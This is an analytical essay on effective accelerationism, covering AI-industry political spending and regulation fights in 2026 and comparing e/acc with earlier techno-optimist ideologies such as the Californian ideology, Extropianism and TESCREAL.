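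A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that his company, Anthropic, gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not go to elections. The Extropians' opponents in 2001 had fewer resources and relied on newspaper advertisements.

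The networks fought hardest over the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, over two fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all the primaries.

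Bores came second. Leading the Future had beaten him even though nearly twice as much outside AI money supported him as opposed him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The network may have hoped to frighten other politicians away from the subject. Bores's defeat was useful for that purpose whoever won the seat, though candidates could also see from Lasher's victory that they could talk about AI safety and win.

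After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

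Among the close races in November, the industry spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sam Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

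Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that anger over data centers helped the Democrats win control of Congress while "pro-acceleration groups" struggled to turn their spending into victories. The candidates' results are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, including those whom Public First supported, so part of the explanation must be that Republicans did badly overall. The ballot measures isolate the issue better, but a person can vote against a data center because of electricity bills or noise and have no opinion about human extinction.

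In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, the technology critic Molly White (2026), who tracks this spending, counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner the morning after the election. Candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of them. These results reflect cryptocurrency spending more than AI spending, because AI super PACs of both kinds spent only $79 million of the $250 million.

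### A government that took models off the market

Trump talks like an accelerationist. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described him as "all gas, no brakes" on AI. In September 2026, Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fear of an AI takeover was a hoax.

Trump's administration has nevertheless done more to keep finished AI models from their users than SB 1047 would have. In June 2026 he signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's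 request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* compares the effective accelerationists to people who have shot off their own toes. The headline is about half right. Trump's officials did slow particular companies at particular moments, but they have no general plan to hold the technology back. "Decel" describes Trump poorly, because he rejects a slowdown whenever someone proposes one, and the withdrawal lasted only 19 days.

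For e/acc's founders, who distrust top-down control, this may still be worse than a slowdown with clear rules. Under SB 1047, developers would at least have known in advance what they had to do. In June, Anthropic lost its products because of an executive branch decision, and other companies had little way of knowing whether they would be next.

### The laboratories ask for a slowdown

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building new AI. They wanted to be able to slow down later, whereas the 2023 pause letter had asked laboratories to stop at once. The letter was a setback for e/acc because these were the engineers Verdon had hoped to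 win over.

Their bosses followed, beginning with Amodei, who published an essay on September 12 calling for a slower pace and government oversight. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest laboratories rarely agreed on anything. On September 29 the laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

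On November 30, four years after the release of ChatGPT, leaders of AI companies again called for controls on AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarizes their proposals. Amodei suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his plan, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block a training run or a release. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligent AI could exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

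Brockman was therefore asking for limits on AI a few weeks after an election in which he had been one of the largest donors to the network that campaigned for light regulation. He would count as both an accelerationist and a decel. He may see no contradiction, since a national law could override state laws and still be strict about superintelligence.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company gets the government to write rules that hurt its competitors. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that a business adapting a small model for its own use can't. Andreessen had made much the same argument about the Bootleggers in 2023.

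Whether Sacks is right depends on which models a law would cover. Amodei aimed his proposals at the most advanced laboratories, not at a company that customizes a small model to answer customers' emails. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. So Sacks has some reason to expect that rules for a few laboratories would spread to smaller companies.

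The waiting period fits his theory less well, because it would most disadvantage whichever company was ahead, and in November 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front. Amodei also confirmed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks and postponed some releases. This was a small sacrifice, but the executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023 had made none.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

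Chip stocks fell on the Monday after Amodei's September essay. Trump responded with posts alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and saying that only China was happy about it. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, targeted effective altruism specifically. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported for Axios on September 15 that an account with the handle @DoWCTO had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, confirmed the post for *Fortune* and also quoted its promise that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter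 With Effective Altruism?*, described the accompanying photograph of Trump with a raised fist.

*P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion piece in a London student newspaper, quotes a stronger version of the caption, "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", and dates it to September 16. Axios had reported the slogan a day earlier without this sentence. Mathur may have seen a second post or misremembered the first, so the shorter version is safer to quote.

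The post was part of a larger effort. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had been attacking effective altruism for several years, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2026), whose ideas helped inspire effective altruism, mentions a White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families". He also cites the movement's donations to charities that save lives.

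The administration had used the name "effective altruism" before, in a dispute that had little to do with the speed of AI development. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and the company refused. Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, in a statement reproduced in *Department of War*, a post on the movement's forum. He wanted a supplier to obey him, and he used the label to explain why it refused.

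"Effective altruism" was also a convenient name for the whole AI risk movement. Forlini notes that most effective altruists lean left and that critics can easily portray them as an odd elite. Attacking them is simpler than explaining why Hinton is wrong. But neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, and many of the people who fear AI have never heard of the movement. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and the campaign gave them no reason to change their minds.

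### How much of this was e/acc

Andreessen is the clearest link between e/acc and political power. He has used the label and helps fund Leading the Future, and eNCA reports that he and Sacks have considerable influence in the White House. Tan also used the label while his incubator was opposing SB 1047.

Sacks is a harder case because he makes several of e/acc's arguments. He warned that the real aim of AI safety was "Global AI Governance", which he called a power grab by bureaucrats and globalist institutions. Verdon and Bayeslord fear much the same thing. But conservatives were warning about world government long before 2022, and Sacks could have reached this view without reading any e/acc writing. Huang sells chips and would lose sales in a slowdown. Trump's stated reasons are competition with China and the growth of the industry. Everyone in this group could hold their position without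 sharing e/acc's belief that the universe favors intelligence.

Journalists now use the label loosely, which makes the movement look more powerful. Mathur writes that Andreessen launched e/acc with Verdon, although in early 2023 Andreessen was still asking the founders what it meant. Chow's term "pro-acceleration groups" would cover any donor who wants fewer rules.

Andreessen Horowitz was also a major donor to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as the model for the AI networks. Fairshake raised a huge sum, spent heavily against a few opponents and gave smaller amounts to friendly candidates in safe seats. The safe seats let it claim 86 wins in 93 races in 2026, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Cryptocurrency companies spent $170 million on the midterms, more than twice as much as both AI networks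 together, although they had neither a cosmology nor effective altruist opponents. The same investors would probably have paid for something like Leading the Future if e/acc had never existed.

Better evidence of influence would be an official or donor who changed position after talking to e/acc's founders, or a former follower who wrote government policy. Emails and drafts could show where a phrase came from, much as Musk's lawsuit revealed how OpenAI's directors came to fire Altman. The attack on effective altruism is the most promising place to look, because e/acc's founders were unusual in 2022 in treating a small philanthropic movement as the enemy of technological progress, and the Pentagon used a meme to treat it the same way four years later.

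That idea could have come from other sources. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had made effective altruism notorious, and Hegseth had his own quarrel with Anthropic. The remark about shrimp mocks effective altruists' concern for animals, which does not appear in the July 2022 text. Whoever wrote the memo could have picked up the joke almost anywhere online.

Another test is whether the accelerationists' political allies ask for anything that e/acc's ideas support but the industry's interests do not. Verdon fears that one company will get far ahead of the rest, so he might want computing power spread among many developers, which the largest companies would have no reason to lobby for. Leading the Future's main demand is a single national rulebook, which almost any business operating in fifty states would like. This demand is also slightly awkward for e/acc, because Verdon and Bayeslord argued that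 progress depends on variety and experiment, and fifty states with different AI laws would provide more of both than one national law. They could answer, as the industry's lobbyists do, that a light national law would leave companies freer to experiment.

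## New movement or new name: the arguments compared

People who call e/acc an old ideology under a new name disagree about which old ideology it is. Some say it is the Californian ideology, while others see ordinary free-market economics, a cover for business interests, or a close relative of effective altruism. Each view implies that e/acc's followers would behave differently, so what they have done since 2022 can support one view and count against another.

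### The Californian ideology revived

Barbrook and Cameron wanted to explain how hippies and free-market conservatives came to share beliefs. In May 1969 the two groups were enemies. Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters in a Berkeley park, and one man died and 128 people needed hospital treatment in the fighting.

Some of the hippies thought technology would bring the free society they wanted, with an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak online without censorship. Conservatives hoped for an electronic marketplace where anyone could become an entrepreneur. By 1995 the Californian ideology combined these hopes, and its believers never had to choose between them because they expected technology to deliver the future by itself. A shared dislike of government united the two groups. The hippies resented the state for funding weapons, and the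 conservatives for interfering with markets.

Barbrook and Cameron mainly complained that the believers ignored the people whose labor their freedom depended on. The second half of their essay, as posted on the mailing list nettime, compares the believers with their hero Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty and owned nearly 200 slaves. Barbrook and Cameron thought a "Jeffersonian democracy" online would free skilled workers and leave out the poorer, mostly non-white Californians who made their chips and looked after their children. They interpreted the search for artificial intelligence as a wish for slaves who would never rebel. As an alternative, they pointed to Minitel, a network the French state launched in 1981. The state gave away terminals, and millions of people used the network.

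Silicon Valley's boosters dismissed Barbrook and Cameron's essay as the work of "looney lefties", according to the publisher of a later edition. Andreessen has since embraced the term "Californian ideology". Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, quotes him as saying that the ideology "was real and correct". Schneider, a media scholar, thinks it retreated during Trump's first term, when technology workers staged walkouts and forced their employers to drop military and immigration contracts, and returned in 2025. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) similarly treats the Californian ideology and e/acc as earlier and later forms of the belief that technology solves problems better than anything else.

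*Wired*'s heroes and villains also look familiar. Karpf's *That old WIRED ideology* compares three of the magazine's interviews from 1994, after a $33 billion merger between a cable company and a telephone company collapsed. *Wired* portrayed the two chief executives as Mad Max and Conan the Barbarian. The cable executive, John Malone, suggested shooting Reed Hundt, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, and the interviewer advised him to say he was kidding. *Wired*'s first question to Hundt in his own interview was why he was so unpopular.

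If e/acc is this ideology revived, its followers should distrust regulators, treat markets as a force of nature and forget how much public money has helped them. They fit this description well. Andreessen co-wrote the Mosaic browser at a US government-funded research center (The Conversation, 2023). Even his wish for government help against China has a precedent. Barbrook and Cameron noted that California's libertarian computer makers had "no ideological qualms" about joining a state-sponsored cartel when Japanese companies threatened the American chip industry.

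The revival theory explains e/acc's opponents less well. Schneider can tell his story of retreat and return through employees, unions and content moderators without mentioning effective altruists, even though e/acc's founders named their movement after effective altruism. The founders also want AI to be humanity's successor, which is hard to reconcile with Barbrook and Cameron's description of people looking for obedient slaves.

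### Market libertarianism renamed

Xenogothic, an accelerationist of the older kind, calls e/acc "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". The critic Mark Fisher had wanted to speed up only what capitalism creates but also holds back, such as desires it can't satisfy, so that people would come to need a different system. E/acc's followers kept the call to speed up but dropped the aim of replacing capitalism.

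*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the related criticism that e/acc's faith in markets is more worrying than its faith in technology, because its followers want to run twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system.

On this view, e/acc's followers should accept whatever companies and customers freely choose, but they often don't. When an AI company trains its model to refuse some requests, it makes a business decision, and customers who dislike it can go elsewhere. Yet Verdon told companies to stop "neutering" their models. A strict libertarian also wouldn't object to a billionaire spending his own money on AI safety research, but Verdon does, because he thinks the pessimism it produces spreads among engineers.

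He also defends competition outside markets. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* he contrasted China's single Covid policy with the different policies of American state governments, which he thought had found a good compromise sooner. In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and Bayeslord imagine an archipelago of "network states" with different rules that compete for members and capital. This goes further than an argument for free markets, though most libertarians would welcome it.

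A commenter on the LessWrong post *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* suggested that e/acc and its opponents differ mainly over whether markets align AI by themselves. If so, e/acc takes an old belief, that competition produces good products such as telephones, and extends it to the new claim that competition will keep a machine smarter than its makers friendly.

### A cover for business interests

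Molly White argues in Citation Needed that effective altruism and effective accelerationism both let wealthy people justify almost anything they already wanted to do. An effective altruist can take a job at a dubious company in order to donate the salary, and an accelerationist can treat any restraint on business as an obstacle to saving lives. She asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and then decided their own wealth was indefensible. Mother Jones calls effective accelerationism a trendy phrase "passing itself off as an ideology".

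White also thinks both movements benefit AI companies by making superintelligence seem close. People arguing about extinction or the end of disease give less attention to badly paid data workers, biased algorithms and artists' rights.

If she is right, people's opinions about AI should match their financial interests. Andreessen's do, and so do those of many donors to Leading the Future. Verdon's case is more mixed, since he now runs an AI hardware company but gave up a well-paid job to do so. Many of the engineers in the early audio rooms fit her claim less well, because they risked trouble at work for their opinions.

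White's theory has more trouble explaining the heads of the leading laboratories, who in 2026 asked for limits on a technology that was making them rich. White could answer, as David Sacks did, that regulation would protect them from smaller competitors. But if asking for speed and asking for delay both count as self-interest, her theory can't predict which one an executive will choose. It also doesn't explain why two sides that disguise the same interests would spend more than $20 million against each other in one New York primary, although the donors did include rival companies.

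White's account is much better at explaining why rich people supported e/acc than why a few anonymous engineers invented it.

### An inch from effective altruism

In Truthdig, Torres imagines a five-foot-wide map of ideologies. Torres places e/acc and effective altruism about an inch apart on it, and AI ethics, the study of harms AI is already causing, about three feet from both.

Torres and Timnit Gebru place effective altruism in what they call the TESCREAL bundle, and Torres regards e/acc as a variant of it. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarianism is the belief that AI will bring about the singularity, cosmism is the hope of spreading through space and redesigning galaxies, and Rationalism here means the culture around LessWrong. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the bundle to connect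 the AI safety movement with the history of eugenics.

E/acc's founders, at least, share several views with the longtermists. Both groups want an enormous civilization that spreads through space, and both would accept machines as successors if the machines were conscious. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, worries that technological stagnation could make extinction more likely, and Verdon thinks stagnation is "far more dangerous than growth". Toby Ord, another co-founder, proposed extending the Kardashev scale to a civilization that uses all the energy in the universe. Verdon has said that the two movements "align on quite a few things".

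Torres's view implies that the quarrel would mostly disappear if the two sides agreed about the danger of AI, and some doomers confirm this. Someone on Twitter asked what to call people who support e/acc on everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, replied "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after the board fired Altman, described himself as "basically e/acc" on everything except attempts to build human-level AI.

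The theory works less well outside this small group of futurists. Effective altruists and Verdon would still disagree about charity if AI did not exist. Many people also joined one side or the other with no interest in redesigning galaxies. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports a further objection, that the bundle mixes up distinct ideas and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

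### An Extropian's welcome

Giulio Prisco reaches a similar conclusion about e/acc's ancestry but is pleased by it. He discovered extropy in the 1990s and has called himself an Extropian since. In Turing Church he writes that e/acc gives him "similar vibes", and that he looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none. His judgment that the two movements are alike is more reliable than that of most critics, because he knows both and doesn't want to belittle either.

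But Prisco also notices that e/acc is "mostly about AI" at the moment, whereas the Extropians discussed AI alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology, space travel and copying minds into computers. He suspects that scientists will need new physics to understand how life and consciousness arise, so he can welcome e/acc without being convinced by its account of either.

E/acc's resemblance to the Extropians can't settle whether it is new, because its opponents resemble them too. Even the older accelerationism may be related to Extropianism. Evans (2025) describes the version that Nick Land and others developed in the 1990s as a nihilist form of Californian Extropianism. Shared Extropian roots explain what both accelerationists and their opponents hope for, but not why they came to disagree.

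### Technologists who fear their own work

Nadia Asparouhova (2024) makes the best case that something new happened. She argues in The New Atlantis that e/acc's followers are reacting to the "anomalous behavior of tech leaders to worry about their own work".

But she doesn't think this explains e/acc's popularity, because many of the people who liked it had nothing to do with AI. She traces its wider appeal to the public backlash against the technology industry in the 2010s. Before then, she writes, founders were used to admiration and had what the investor Peter Thiel called "indefinite optimism", expecting a better future without planning one. In one of her examples, a programmer in New York offered a homeless man either $100 or coding lessons. The man chose the lessons, and together they built a ridesharing app, but two years later he was still homeless.

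After the 2016 election, many Americans blamed technology companies for the country's divisions. Some technologists felt remorse and began to campaign against the harms of social media. Others turned to reactionary politics, to local elections in San Francisco, or to the study of why economic progress had slowed. E/acc's followers saw the typical decel as an employee of a large technology company who cared more about promotion than about making history, whether or not they had ever thought about human extinction.

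Dave Karpf doubts that optimism about technology ever lost out to pessimism. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, his reply to Andreessen's manifesto, he points out that during the backlash technology companies reached trillion-dollar valuations and the number of technology billionaires grew. Louis Rossetto, *Wired*'s co-founder, was already making Andreessen's complaint about pessimism in the 1990s, and was still calling for "militant optimism" in 2018.

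Karpf is right about money and power, but Asparouhova is describing how technologists felt, and they could feel unpopular even while they were rich. Rossetto blamed the media and the government, while e/acc's founders blamed other technologists. The walkouts that Schneider describes support Asparouhova on this point. They also show that doubts about military contracts and immigration enforcement had spread inside the companies before most employees had heard of AI risk, so fear of AI was only one reason technologists had begun to oppose one another.

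### Four movements compared

The comparison should also include the accelerationism of the 2010s, which gave e/acc its name. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, describes a movement of blogs, tweets and manifestos, some by authors whose identity readers had to guess. Noys, who coined the term "accelerationism" and has long criticized the movement, says it attacked "folk politics", meaning a left attached to community, nature and limits.

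The new technology that excited *Wired* was the web browser. *Moment of Wired* (2022) quotes the magazine as saying in October 1994 that Mosaic was "merely the most pleasurable way" to find information online and had caused unprecedented excitement.

| | *Wired*-era optimism | Extropianism | 2010s accelerationism | e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | A force of nature | A model for social order | The left wanted to get past capitalism; Land admired it | A form of intelligence |
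| The state | Should keep out | Should shrink or disappear | No common view | Should not regulate; Andreessen wants its help against China |
| Posthuman futures | A fringe interest | Central | Central for Land, less so for the left | Central for the founders, optional for followers |
| Named enemies | Regulators, old media, pessimists | Death, the state, "neophobes" | "Folk politics" | Effective altruists, "doomers", "decels" |
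| Organized AI risk opponent | None | None at first; its later leaders were friends | Existed, but was not the main target | Yes, from the start |
| Physics | Little; more use of Darwin | Extropy as a metaphor | Little | Thermodynamics as a foundation |
| Form of organization | Magazine, think tanks | Journal, institute, mailing list | Blogs, Twitter, manifestos | Pseudonyms, memes, audio rooms, profile tags |
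| Working AI | Narrow programs; the internet was the main product | Narrow programs and forecasts | Improving, but not central | Language models, soon including ChatGPT |

The way e/acc is organized looks more original when compared with the Extropians than with the accelerationists of the 2010s. Its physics-based argument is unusual, but followers can ignore it. E/acc differs most clearly from all three predecessors in that it emerged when AI already worked and opposed an AI risk movement from the start.

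The 2010s column also shows that accelerationism and the AI risk movement can coexist without conflict. Srnicek and Williams published their ideas years after Yudkowsky's institute began warning about AI, but they were arguing with others on the left about capitalism. E/acc's founders chose the AI risk movement as their opponent, partly because they worked in the industry where it was recruiting.

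### If nobody had organized against AI risk

Without LessWrong, an institute for studying AI's dangers, or effective altruist money for AI safety, e/acc would at least have needed another name. Its founders would have lacked the shared target that made them friends, and Bayeslord would have had no paper by Bostrom to worry about.

They would still have had plenty to complain about. In the early 2023 conversation, Verdon called the lack of progress in theoretical physics since the 1970s "heartbreaking". He also described a gloom of his own, unrelated to AI. He said mathematicians and physicists can start thinking about the eventual heat death of the universe and conclude that there is no point to anything. He got out of this gloom by trying to understand where life and intelligence came from and where they were going. Lonsdale says Verdon started e/acc to counter the degrowth movement as well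 as the doomers.

Such memories are weak evidence, because people often make the story of how they began neater than it was. Groups that grew out of the same discontent but had other concerns are better evidence. In a 2019 article, the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a science of progress. The article encouraged a movement that studies why growth has slowed. A related movement, "abundance", wants to remove obstacles to housing, clean energy and research. Asparouhova thinks these efforts and e/acc have the same psychological origin.

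Without an AI risk movement, many of e/acc's followers would probably have joined something like the progress movement. Andreessen hardly needed e/acc to make his case, since he had already published the essay "It's Time to Build" in 2020. But it is hard to imagine the founders forming this particular group without effective altruists to make fun of.

Torres, however, believes that the TESCREAL ideologies started the race to build AGI, and Yudkowsky's institute did begin by trying to speed AI up. If Torres is right, AI might have been much weaker in 2022 without these people, and e/acc would have lacked both its opponent and the technology it most wants to accelerate. Nobody can say how much weaker, because companies had strong commercial reasons to develop AI anyway.

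### Agreeing about almost everything

Torres calls the disagreement a "family dispute", which makes it sound less important than its participants think it is. Shared premises don't all matter equally. Two engineers can agree about where a bridge should go, what it should cost and how many people will use it, but if only one of them thinks it will collapse, they will disagree about whether to open it.

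Optimists could answer critics like Kirkpatrick Sale by defending progress, but that defense doesn't answer Emmett Shear, who says he is a techno-optimist and "ALSO believes" that human-level AI might be catastrophic.

In the early 2023 conversation, Amjad Masad, the head of Replit, compared e/acc's opponents with Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who thought industrial civilization was a mistake. Masad didn't want to return to a pre-industrial society and thought returning to one would take enormous destruction. But he found Kaczynski's position more honest than that of "modern elites" who want to keep industrial society and control its resources. So he understood that his opponents weren't Luddites, and concluded that they wanted power.

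The two sides ultimately want different things, since longtermists generally care about how well future beings live, while Verdon cares more about energy, intelligence and persistence. Torres thinks the two goals would lead to nearly the same future. But a galaxy full of conscious, brilliant and miserable machines could score highly on Verdon's measure, and longtermists would regard it as a disaster.

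The premises e/acc shares with 1990s techno-optimism are therefore good evidence that its hopes are old, but weak evidence that its conflict with the AI risk movement is old too. Earlier optimists had never faced a well-funded movement that shared so many of their hopes and still wanted them to stop.

### More than two camps

White warned in 2023 against treating the debate over AI as a contest between effective altruists and accelerationists. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point about researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination, and those who fear losing control of advanced AI. When the pause letter came out, many in the first group, though not accelerationists, criticized it for drawing attention away from harms that AI companies were already causing.

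Bristow and colleagues also list disputed questions, including whether intelligence can be measured, whether open models will be dangerous, and whether AI companies benefit from talk about extinction. Opponents sometimes give the same answer. White and Andreessen both think that some companies benefit from such talk, though she considers him a shallow thinker and he wants to be free of the regulations she supports.

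Karpf argues that people can change technology's direction as well as its speed, so he rejects a single scale from slow to fast. A government could pay for more chip factories, which would speed AI up, and also protect patients' privacy and require audits for biased data. He calls people who ask such practical questions pragmatists, and thinks Andreessen mistakes them for pessimists. Marcus doesn't fit the scale either, since he admires Andreessen's optimism but objects to his lack of respect for data and for people who disagree.

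An organized AI risk movement can exist despite this objection, just as environmental groups are organized even though most people with opinions about pollution don't belong to one. But the objection weakens e/acc's claim to be fighting a single enemy. It also makes Torres's inch look less significant, since two positions on a map can seem close together because all the others are so far away.

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* quotes the historian Fred Turner, who says that Silicon Valley's accelerationists hope to get rid of left and right "if we just get technology right". But e/acc still divides people into two sides, those who want to speed technology up and those who want to slow it down. It has no term but "decel" for an illustrator who wants to be paid when a company trains AI on her drawings, even though she may not care how quickly the next model arrives.
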